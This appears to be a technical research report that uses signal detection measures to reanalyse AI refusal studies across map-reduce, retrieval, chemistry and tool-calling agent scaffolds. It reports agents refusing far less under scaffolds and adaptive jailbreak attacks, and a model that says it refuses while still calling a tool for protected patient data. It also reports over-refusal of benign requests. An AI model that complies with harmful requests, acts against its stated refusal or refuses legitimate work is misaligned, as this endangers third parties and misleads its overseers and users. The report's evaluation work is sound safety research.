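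Subtracting the 104 correct refusals leaves 352 benign requests answered and 23 refused, so F was 6.1%. Because the published percentages are rounded, each value of F could be off by about 0.6 percentage points. The resulting estimates are:

| Llama 4 | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 94.4% | 21.9% | 2.37 | −0.41 |
| Map-reduce | 83.2% | 6.1% | 2.51 | +0.29 |

This result is close to that of the invented scaffold A from the start of the report. Llama 4 answered 14 more of the harmful requests and 59 more of the benign ones. It went from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, while its ability to separate the two sets hardly changed. If d′ had stayed at 2.37 while H fell to 83.2%, the system would have refused 30 benign requests instead of the 23 it did refuse.

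The threshold, c, changed by 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% range of 0.44 to 0.95. The measure of judgment, d′, changed by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.26 and a 95% range of −0.37 to +0.65. The threshold clearly moved, but judgment could have become moderately worse or moderately better. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95 for the direct call and could have been anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98 with map-reduce.

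These standard errors treat the two runs as independent, although both used the same requests. Llama 4 is more likely to refuse a request in one set-up if it refuses it in the other, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. But if the harmful and benign curves differ in width, a shift this large could change d′ by itself.

About three-quarters of the variance in the d′ comparison comes from the harmful requests, of which there are only 125, so adding benign requests would do little to settle whether d′ changed. Half of the total variance comes from harmful requests in the direct call, where Llama 4 answered only seven. A few more or fewer answers there would have changed the result noticeably. Cutting the 95% margin of error from 0.51 to 0.20 would take about 800 harmful requests and 2,400 benign ones at the same proportions.

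The scoring could also create the shift. A reducer may combine one worker's refusal with two workers' helpful answers, producing a partial refusal that a direct call would seldom produce. If the judge counts these mixtures as compliance, both kinds of refusal will seem rarer. When a second model labelled 50 responses from the refusal test, it agreed only moderately with the main scoring (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Labelling may therefore explain some of the 0.70, but the labels would have to be badly skewed to explain all of it.

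### Three benign requests for every harmful one

Llama 4's accuracy on the refusal test rose by nine points even though it answered 21 harmful requests, up from seven. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the mix of requests in the test.

With 125 harmful and 375 benign requests, accuracy is

0.25 × H + 0.75 × (1 − F)

A one-point drop in F therefore raises the score three times as much as a one-point drop in H lowers it. GPT-5.2's 20-point fall in F added 15 points to its accuracy, and H would have had to fall by 60 points to cancel that out. A program that answered every request would score 75%, while the six models averaged 74.5% in direct calls. GPT-5.2 could not have scored more than 57.2% in a direct call, even if it had refused every harmful request.

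The next table keeps Llama 4's estimated H and F and changes only the mix.

| Harmful share of the test | Direct call | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the actual test) | 82.2% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 90.3% | 85.9% |

Map-reduce does nine points better than the other set-up on the actual test, but more than four points worse when the mix of harmful and harmless requests is reversed. The two set-ups tie when about 58% of the requests are harmful.

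Signal detection theory also gives the threshold that maximizes accuracy. When benign requests are three times as common, the system should refuse only those scores at which the harmful curve is at least three times as high as the benign one. For two bell curves of equal width, that puts the best criterion at

c = ln(3) / d′ = 1.10 / 2.37 = +0.46

Map-reduce moved Llama 4's criterion from −0.41 to +0.29, most of the way to the best criterion. If d′ had stayed at 2.37, this shift alone would have raised accuracy to 90.1%, accounting for about eight of the nine percentage points gained. With the mix reversed, the best criterion would be −0.46, very close to Llama 4's −0.41 in the direct call.

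Whether the lenient threshold is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 gained about four benign answers for each additional harmful one, so someone who considers a harmful answer less than about four times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer map-reduce on this set of requests. Accuracy counts the two errors as equally bad.

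The 8.4-point rise across the six models is just as ambiguous. F could have fallen by 11 points with no change in H, which would mean better judgment. F could also have fallen by 15 points and H by 11, much as they did for Llama 4.

### The missing answer options

Models did much worse on the multiple-choice tests under map-reduce. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. On BBQ, which uses questions about short passages to test for social bias, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. A change in refusal threshold can't explain these results, because the model's task is to choose an option.

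Much of the loss seems to come from information that never reached the workers. In the traced runs, half of the original requests contained marked answer options, but only eight of the 423 worker inputs did. Gringras then gave the workers the options on 200 questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The GPT-5.2 estimate is very uncertain (4% to 67%). Adding the options also changed the workers' prompt in other ways.

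Extra calls do not seem to be the problem. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave three workers the full question and had a final call combine their answers. Across five models, 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice responses were correct, the same number as with direct calls.

The reducer always had the answer options, yet it often gave the wrong answer after the workers had answered without them. Its access to the original request is therefore less reassuring than it might otherwise be, since workers that lacked the sentence about the chalk could also mislead it. Llama 4's refusals show no clear sign of this, but Llama 4 may be a poor guide to the other models. It lost only 15 of the 200 questions under map-reduce and recovered none when the workers were given the options. Opus lost 32 and recovered 29, so it seems to depend much more on what the workers receive.

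Missing information can also make a model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear. The study's sycophancy test describes the user to the model before asking for an opinion. Llama 4 resisted agreeing with the user in 11.0% of direct calls. Under map-reduce, it resisted in 35.8% of cases where its sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, but in only 12.4% of cases where the sub-questions mentioned these details. Gringras sorted the cases after seeing the sub-questions, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

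The experiment that gave workers full questions covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and factual knowledge, but not refusals. Running it on the refusal test would help separate the two explanations for Llama 4's drop in refusals. Splitting can't hide the intent of a request from workers that receive all of it, so if H and F still fell together, the cause would have to be how the pipeline presents the task.

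## Retrieval agents that refuse less

Unlike a map-reduce worker, the model in a retrieval agent sees the user's whole request, with retrieved text added. It still tends to refuse less than it does in a direct call. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compared a direct call with three agents, one that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web, and ran each agent with and without a safety prompt. They also tested direct calls to an "uncensored" copy of each open model, altered to remove the internal signals that lead to refusal.

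The harmful requests were XSTest's 200 unsafe questions and 250 tasks from *SafeArena* (2025), a test of misuse by web agents. The table gives four of the models' refusal rates on the unsafe XSTest questions, with 95% margins of error. It includes only one of the two web agents.

| | Direct call | Uncensored copy | Wikipedia agent | With safety prompt | Web agent | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
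| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 ± 3 | 6 ± 4 | 68 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 55 ± 9 | 77 ± 8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98 ± 2 | 79 ± 6 | 86 ± 5 | 97 ± 3 | 88 ± 5 | 87 ± 5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98 ± 2 | 75 ± 8 | 79 ± 7 | 83 ± 7 | 78 ± 8 | 93 ± 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 ± 3 | – | 85 ± 6 | 76 ± 7 | 89 ± 5 | 94 ± 4 |

Refusal rates on the two harmful sets fell in all 30 combinations of model, agent and test, by an average of 20 percentage points (calculated from the published rates).

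Yu and colleagues emphasize that some agents refused no more often than the uncensored copies, but the uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the unsafe questions, so this is less bad than it sounds. In the main comparison, agents refused clearly less often than the uncensored copies on only one of two additional tests of social bias. That test asks questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent could answer with employment statistics, and it is debatable whether it should have refused. One result from a supplementary experiment is more worrying. A Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning refused 36% of SafeArena's harmful tasks, while the uncensored copy refused 54%.

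The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On average, the prompt recovered about nine of the 20 points lost, but in six of the 30 combinations the agent refused less with the prompt than without it. The gains don't show that the prompt restored the agent's judgment, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts stressing refusal mainly move the refusal threshold.

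### Instructions, meaning and content

Yu and colleagues suspect that the agent's instructions make it refuse less. A model told to search, fetch and summarize may focus on finishing the task and give less weight to whether it should do it.

There are at least two other explanations. The retrieved text could change what the request appears to mean. For example, a question about kidnapping might look like research when it comes with an encyclopedia article on famous cases. Or the text could contain a harmful answer that the model would not have produced by itself.

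Some of the study's comparisons count against this last explanation. The web presumably offers more harmful material than Wikipedia, yet refusals fell by about 19 points with the Wikipedia agent and by 21 and 19 with the web agents. With Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop, and adding more made little difference. Better search queries tripled the share of relevant documents found on a separate fact-checking test, but they did not make the agent less safe.

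These results don't separate the effect of the instructions from a change in apparent meaning, because every agent had both search instructions and retrieved text. The safety prompt doesn't separate them either, since it could raise refusals regardless of what had lowered them.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied the two separately. They gave eight open models harmful requests and had a model judge score the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

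| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted in | 2.47 |
| The request, with an instruction to fetch a relevant page | 2.66 |
| An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a second message | 2.44 |
| The request, with an instruction to fetch an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

Pasting in the page without using a tool produced more than three-quarters of the increase. Search instructions therefore can't explain most of it, although the pasted version also told the model to base its answer on the page. Fetching the page before the request arrived removed about a quarter of the increase. Nawal and colleagues think a model is less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request.

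Even pages that warned against or opposed the harmful behavior raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. These pages often lacked the harmful details in the responses, and hiding topic-specific words restored refusals. The pages seem to have prompted the model to use what it already knew.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found something similar with Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of harmful questions when given no documents and 7.9% when given documents rated safe. The rate was 31.5% when at least one document was unsafe, so the documents' content matters too.

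Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this more directly by controlling whether the documents contained the harmful answer. All five models gave their most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, harmfulness was roughly at or below the no-document level for three models, slightly above it for Phi-4, and clearly above it only for Qwen2.5-7B.

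The studies agree on the three models they share, although this result looks inconsistent with the effect of the warning pages. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, warning pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but had no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Documents that supply an answer seem to weaken safety in most of these models, while documents that only discuss the topic seem to do so in just some of them.

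Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found a problem with using irrelevant pages as a control. Models given random documents often declined because the documents lacked the answer, not because the request was harmful. This may partly explain the low score for irrelevant pages in the table.

Having tools available may reduce refusals even before the agent has retrieved anything. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a system prompt encouraging tool use had little effect on refusals when no tools were present. Showing the models the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when they had to reply in words. Information about harm remained readable in the models' internal activations, but that signal had to be stronger before they refused. This is evidence for a higher refusal threshold, though the experiment used AgentHarm's tasks and did not test agents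 that had read a retrieved page.

### The missing false-alarm rate

None of the four tests in the main comparison by Yu and colleagues gives a false-alarm rate. They also ran Llama on XSTest's 250 safe questions, with and without the web agent, but scored the answers only for harmfulness. The averages were 4.45 and 4.39 out of 5, where 5 is harmless. A needless refusal can score 5, so these averages don't measure the false-alarm rate. SafeArena also has safe tasks, but it reports how often agents complete them, not how often they refuse.

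Llama's hit rate on XSTest fell from 98% in the direct call to 88% with the web agent, so z(H) fell by 0.88 standard deviations, from 2.05 to 1.17. If only the threshold moved, z(F) must have fallen by 0.88 too. The next table shows what that would mean for three assumed values of F in the direct call.

| F in the direct call (assumed) | d′ in the direct call | F with the agent if only the threshold moved | d′ with the agent if F did not change |
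|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.34 | 1.5% | 2.46 |
| 20% | 2.90 | 4.3% | 2.02 |
| 30% | 2.58 | 8.0% | 1.70 |

Suppose Llama refused 50 of the 250 safe questions (20%) in the direct call. If it refused about 11 (4%) with the web agent, its judgment was unchanged. More refusals would mean a loss of sensitivity, and fewer would mean that the agent separated the two sets better than the bare model did. Because the two hit rates are uncertain, a pure threshold shift is compatible with a refusal rate on safe questions of between about 1% and 11%. If that rate stayed near 20%, however, the agent lost judgment. Scoring the existing answers to the safe questions for refusals would largely settle this.

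Other studies give conflicting hints about F. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which uses unanswerable questions instead of harmful ones, adding search overturned 20% to 67% of the models' correct refusals and corrected only 4% to 17% of their failures. If search makes models more likely to answer in general, F should fall along with H.

Retrieved text can also raise F. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired benign questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the benign questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased, which suggests that the surrounding text can make an innocent question look dangerous. If retrieval has this effect and also makes harmful requests look more innocent, sensitivity must fall.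 However, Maskey and colleagues added the harmful passages deliberately, and an ordinary search may return far fewer.

The closest thing to a two-sided test of a retrieval agent measures whether it fetches a page at all. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models the same web addresses with either a harmful request or a request for a summary. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and at least 95% of the summaries, so they distinguished between the two. But a summary is an easy benign case, and when the benign task was closer to the harmful one, such as fact-checking or education on the same topic, Mistral-7B fetched only a third of the pages. The other six models still fetched nearly all of them. If declining to fetch counts as refusal, Mistral's calculated d′ drops from 3.1 with the summaries to 1.0 with the closer tasks.

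A model can decline to fetch a page and still help with a harmful request. Mistral fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer from memory to another 60%. The experiment also has no matched set of benign and harmful requests run without the tool, so it can't show whether retrieval changed the model's judgment.

Training can reduce harmful answers far more than Yu and colleagues' safety prompts did, but it raises the same question. In *SafeSearch*, F. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B search agent with rewards for correct answers, safe responses and safe search queries. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the agent gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for an agent trained only to answer questions correctly. Removing unsafe documents from the second agent's search results lowered its rate only to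 35.2%. The safety-trained agent answered trivia questions just as accurately, so it had not stopped answering questions in general. But trivia questions are nothing like the requests an agent should refuse, and the agent could still have become too cautious about harmless questions on dangerous topics.

### Search agents in 2026

Yu and colleagues' results come mainly from small models available in 2025. When the team tested larger versions of Gemma, refusals fell less. With the Wikipedia agent, refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions fell by 31 points for the 1-billion-parameter version and by 6 for the 27-billion version. On SafeArena, the drop for the largest version was still 21 points.

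Later experiments have repeated the basic finding. In *COMPASS* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 25.2% of StrongREJECT requests without search and 49.2% as a search agent. Zhan and colleagues, who used a different model judge, had also found that this model's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.3%. But on the same test they found no increase for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whose rate went from 8.8% to 7.9%.

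Stronger reasoning models can also refuse less when they run as agents. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of harmful science questions, o3-mini refused 73.2% of the questions in direct calls and 34.2% inside DeerFlow, an open-source research agent. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2%, and o3 Deep Research refused 45.0%. The o3-mini comparison is better evidence about scaffolds, because OpenAI trained the model behind Deep Research specifically for browsing, so the o3 comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold.

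*SciHazard* also shows why refusals are becoming a less reliable measure. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the harmful questions in direct calls, but its answers were the least harmful of any standard model's. It seems to have answered many questions while leaving out the dangerous parts. For a model like this, H should count every response that withholds harmful help, and F should count every response that withholds harmless help.

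The effect of retrieval can also be small. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment with warning pages, harmfulness scores rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

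## Chemistry agents tested on harmful requests only

Developers have also built scaffolds for particular sciences, which give a model specialist tools and instructions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested five of them on chemistry. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent connect a model to chemistry software, Biomni and STELLA carry out biomedical research, and DrugAgent uses several cooperating agents to write programs for drug discovery. Each scaffold ran with four GPT models, which were also tested without a scaffold.

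The 50 harmful requests come from a question bank that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) published as *SafeSci*. All are requests for ways to alter a compound so that it does more harm. Each system answered every request three times, and three GPT-5.5 judges rated the answers. Two gave yes-or-no verdicts and one scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Because the judges were all the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues sent no benign chemistry requests, so their experiment has no false-alarm rate.

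### Requests sent as written

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which here means the share of the 50 requests that got at least one harmful answer in three tries. These are the results when nobody had reworded the requests to get around refusals:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
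| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

With GPT-5.2, three of the five scaffolds raised the ASR by 18 points or more, while STELLA left it unchanged. DrugAgent's effect shrank from 70 points with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-6-Luna. Better safety training may not explain this drop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so the four columns are not successive versions of one model.

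Counting the best of three tries gives higher rates than counting single responses. Averaged over single responses, DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer 50.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the direct call. These averages are the ones to compare with refusal rates.

### Adaptive attacks

Lee and colleagues also used two fixed adversarial prompts and an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the system's responses. Against GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests in direct calls and on 38% to 60% with the five scaffolds. Against GPT-6-Luna, which had seemed unaffected by scaffolds, it succeeded on 2% in direct calls and on 8% to 30% with scaffolds.

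GPT-5.5's baseline is surprisingly low. In direct calls to the same model, the two fixed prompts succeeded on 20% and 26% of requests, far more often than the more sophisticated attack. That attack ran only once per request because of the cost, and a second run might have given a different baseline. Still, every scaffold raised the success rate by at least 36 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

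Some scaffolds made attacks less successful. With GPT-5.2, CACTUS lowered the adaptive attack's ASR from 56% to 36%, and recorded refusals rose from 10% to 40%, as they would in a stricter system. With one of the fixed prompts, CACTUS also lowered GPT-5.2's average ASR, from 8.0% to 0.7%, but the refusal rate fell too, from 81.3% to 52.0%.

### Responses that are neither refusals nor harmful

This can happen because ASR and refusal measure different things. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, separately from the judges' verdicts on harm. The next table gives averages over single responses to the requests as written. The last column is calculated from the other two and is a minimum, because a response could contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

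| | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct call | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2, CACTUS | 82.0% | 1.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2, DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna, direct call | 46.0% | 2.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna, DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% |

For GPT-5.2 in a direct call, 1 − ASR happens to equal the hit rate. For GPT-6-Luna, 1 − ASR is 97.3%, more than twice the actual refusal rate of 46.0%, measured by keyword matching. If GPT-6-Luna refused 5% of benign requests, for example, its d′ would be 3.6 using 1 − ASR as the hit rate and 1.5 using the actual refusal rate.

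The table also shows that DrugAgent cut GPT-6-Luna's refusals from 46.0% to 8.7%, even though it did not change the model's ASR. It cut the other three models' refusals by 55 to 80 points. DrugAgent made every model much less likely to refuse, but the models differed in how often the judges found the resulting answers harmful.

Nobody has reported what the remaining 90% of GPT-6-Luna's responses in DrugAgent contain. Some may be refusals worded in ways the keyword list doesn't cover, and others may be failed attempts or deliberately limited answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, which may mean general information without usable details. OpenAI uses this training in all its GPT-5 models. However, the policy behind it still calls for a refusal when the user clearly intends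 harm, and these 50 requests state that intent explicitly. One of the published examples of a limited answer also opens with an apology, so a keyword count would probably classify it as a refusal.

### What chemical knowledge does to the ASR

Leaving aside responses that contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content, the average ASR is the product of two shares:

ASR = (share not refused) × (share of those answers that are harmful)

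A scaffold can raise the share of answers judged harmful without changing how often the model refuses. In direct calls, GPT-6-Luna did not refuse 54% of the requests, and the judges found only about 5% of those answers harmful. If better chemistry tools raised that 5% to 50%, the ASR would rise from 2.7% to 27%, even if the model's readiness to refuse and its judgment of the requests stayed the same.

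CACTUS and ChemToolAgent lowered GPT-5.2's refusal rate by about the same amount, 17 and 15 points, but differed widely in the share of unrefused responses that were harmful. The judges found harm in only 2 of the 27 responses that CACTUS did not refuse and in 23 of ChemToolAgent's 24 (calculated from the published rates). Measured by ASR alone, only ChemToolAgent made the model less safe.

ChemToolAgent's higher ASR with GPT-5.2 comes from fewer refusals, since the direct call gave only two unrefused answers and both were harmful. Elsewhere, ASR seems to have changed mostly because the share of unrefused answers that were harmful changed. Under one of the fixed prompts, ChemToolAgent cut GPT-5.6-Luna's average ASR from 26.7% to 8.7%, while refusals fell only slightly, from 41.3% to 38.7%. Here the scaffold seems to have made the answers worse or less complete.

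Tools are probably not the main reason for the increases under the adaptive attack. When Lee and colleagues disabled Biomni's tools, its ASR with GPT-5.5 rose from 56% to 60%. STELLA's fell from 54% to 52% without its external tools. These comparisons are rough because switching off a component can disrupt the rest of the agent, but both results remain far above the 2% for direct calls. So the scaffolds' prompts and the way they organize the model's calls are likelier causes.

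The judges may also fail to distinguish correct chemistry from chemistry that only looks correct. *SciHazard* altered key values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work, and scores from judges that rated overall harm hardly changed. Lee and colleagues had no chemists check the answers, so some of DrugAgent's "successful" responses may be wrong. Such errors would matter a great deal for actual danger but would be little evidence of whether the agent was willing to help.

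### Ordinary science questions as a substitute

Lee and colleagues also gave most of the systems 50 questions from GPQA, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. These questions are benign, so they seem to partly make up for the lack of benign requests in the experiment. GPT-5.2 answered 62% correctly in direct calls, 68% with ChemToolAgent, 70% with Biomni, 76% with STELLA and 28% with DrugAgent.

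Scaffolds that scored higher on science did not consistently have a higher ASR. STELLA gained the most accuracy but left the ASR unchanged, while DrugAgent lost 34 points of accuracy and had the highest ASR.

These accuracy scores can't give a false-alarm rate, though, because an agent can answer wrongly without refusing. DrugAgent's 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The agent might have refused some of the questions, but it might equally have tried to write a drug-discovery program instead of choosing an option. A rise in accuracy wouldn't show that refusals had stayed the same, either. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on safety examples, it refused 83% of risky chemistry questions, up from 37%, and its accuracy on harmless chemistry questions rose from 52% to 77%. In biology, the same training raised refusals from 41% to 95% but lowered accuracy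 from 56% to 42%, a drop they attribute to over-refusal. The training taught the model answers as well as refusals, so accuracy could rise or fall.

GPQA questions are also so innocuous that, as with XSTest's safe questions, even a proper count of refusals could miss a shift toward compliance.

Using the false-alarm rate from *SafeSci* doesn't work either. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 refused 1% of harmless chemistry questions but only 16% of risky ones, compared with 98.7% in Lee and colleagues' direct calls. The 50 requests are only one kind of risky question, and the two teams ran the model and counted refusals differently. *SafeSci* also treats designing a toxic compound from a description as harmless knowledge, on the principle that models should share whatever is already public, though a careful chemist might disagree.

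### Research agents with both refusal rates

*SciHazard* comes closest to the missing comparison. Besides its hazardous questions, it has 600 benign ones that use the same alarming terms but are about defense, detection or emergency treatment. It reports refusal rates on both sets of questions for several models, in direct calls and inside DeerFlow. The values of d′ and c are calculated from these rates.

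| | Hazardous refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, direct call | 73.2% | 34.7% | 1.01 | −0.11 |
| o3-mini, DeerFlow | 34.2% | 0.0% | 1.99 | +1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct call | 53.7% | 54.7% | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeerFlow | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.75 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, direct call | 64.9% | 16.8% | 1.34 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, DeerFlow | 52.5% | 88.3% | −1.13 | −0.63 |

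The agents' rates on benign questions are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so the agents were probably tested on only 60 of those questions, and d′ is calculated on that basis. With 600 questions, d′ would be even higher for the two agents that refused none.

All three models refused fewer hazardous questions inside DeerFlow, which would look like only a loss of safety in a test without benign questions. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also became better at telling hazardous questions from benign ones, even though they were far more lenient. If only its refusal threshold had moved, o3-mini should still have refused about five of the 60 benign questions (8%), but it refused none. Qwen3.5-35B became worse at telling them apart and refused benign questions more often than hazardous ones. *SciHazard* calls that result anomalous, and a technical fault might explain it.

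The first step of *SciHazard*'s refusal check looks for stock phrases. An agent writing a long research report may decline in other words, which would make both of its rates too low.

### The benign requests that would decide the matter

The benign requests missing from the chemistry experiment would ask for changes that make the same compounds less toxic or less corrosive, with answers in the same chemical notation. *SciHazard*'s benign questions are less suitable because detecting a poison is a different kind of task from altering it. *RefusalBench* (2026) matches its biology prompts in a similar way, drawing those that models should refuse from the same database records as its dual-use research prompts.

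The requests would go through all five scaffolds and the direct call, with the same four models and three samples each. Fifty benign requests would need 3,600 responses, the same number as for the harmful requests sent as written.

Some of the benign requests must sound dangerous enough for the bare model to refuse them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a model without a scaffold refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. Safe prompts like these would be little use here because they leave almost no refusals for a scaffold to reduce.

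With GPT-5.2, the hit rate fell from 98.7% for the direct call to 84.0% for ChemToolAgent, a drop of 1.2 standard deviations. If only the threshold shifted, and the direct call refused 30% of benign requests, the agent should refuse about 4% of them.

DrugAgent's drop with GPT-5.2 is 3.1 standard deviations, large enough that even a few refusals of benign requests would suggest a change in judgment. If the agent refused 5% of the benign requests, the direct call would have had to refuse 93% of them for judgment to be unchanged. That figure would be 81% if GPT-5.2's true refusal rate on harmful requests were 95% instead of 98.7%. With a drop this large, these estimates depend heavily on the assumption of equally wide bell curves, but it would be surprising if the direct call refused four-fifths of requests to make chemicals safer.

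The experiment should also record whether each refusal came from the model or from its provider's filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly all the combinations refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A chemistry scaffold rewrites the text that such a filter reads, so it could change the refusal rate without changing how the model responds to a request. The study didn't test the models without a scaffold, so its data can't show how large that effect is.

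Finally, the judges should rate whether the benign answers are useful. This would help explain why GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent seldom refused but almost never gave a harmful answer. If its answers to the benign requests were equally useless, the low ASR would mean that the agent can't do this kind of chemistry. If it reliably made compounds safer but gave no usable help in making them more dangerous, it would be telling the two kinds of request apart even though it rarely refused.

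## Tool-calling agents that refuse in words and act anyway

A user asked Gemma 3 27B, which had access to a simulated hospital database, to fetch a patient's record without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this because it would violate the patient's privacy. Anyone who read only this reply would have counted it as a refusal, but in the same turn Gemma called the record tool and requested the protected health information.

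The example comes from *Behavior Beyond Text*, which has 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, an ordinary request with five tools available, and one with the same tools and more pressure to comply. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered all of them.

Each of the twenty tools has a fixed rule that determines whether a call is forbidden. For example, a rule can flag a call that asks for protected data, lacks a required approval or sends something to an unapproved outside recipient. The rules check only the tool's name and the values the model fills in, so this part of the scoring needs no model judge. The rules flag 1.4% to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools.

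### Refused in chat, unsafe with tools

The study's main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of the harmful requests a model refuses in chat that lead to a forbidden call when it has tools. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the same share for the requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
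|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command-R (7B) | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Llama and Qwen both made unsafe tool calls less often on requests they had refused in chat. Llama made them on 23% of the requests it had refused and 48% of the others, while the difference for Qwen was only ten percentage points. Conditioned divergence corrects for how often a model refuses in chat, but not for how readily it calls tools. Qwen's conditioned divergence is so high partly because it made unsafe calls on more than half of all harmful requests.

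Extra pressure in the prompt affected divergence less than the tools themselves did. The pressure raised divergence from 51.9% to 65.7% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 34.7% for Mistral, made no difference for Llama and Command-R, and slightly lowered divergence for Gemma.

System prompts greatly changed the divergence between what some models said and what they did, but never eliminated it. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt with safety reminders lowered divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised divergence from 25% to 49% for Mistral and from 8% to 18% for Command-R, but lowered it for the other three models. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the safety reminders also made the models less willing to use tools for harmless ones.

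The comparison between chat and tools also has two weaknesses. The versions with tools name a specific tool and the chat versions don't, so the wording changes along with the scaffold. Some chat requests ask for an action that a model without tools can't carry out, such as emailing a student's record, so the reply "I can't fulfill that request" may reflect inability rather than refusal.

This could matter most for Llama, which often refuses without giving a reason. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-70B declined 71% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks in chat without explaining why, and 20% of the benign ones. Some of Llama's divergence may therefore come from requests it would have carried out in chat if it had had the tools.

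### Counting a missing call as caution

Calculating d′ requires a response that a model can give to both harmful and benign requests, such as not calling any tool. H is then the share of harmful requests that lead to no tool call, and F is the same share for benign requests.

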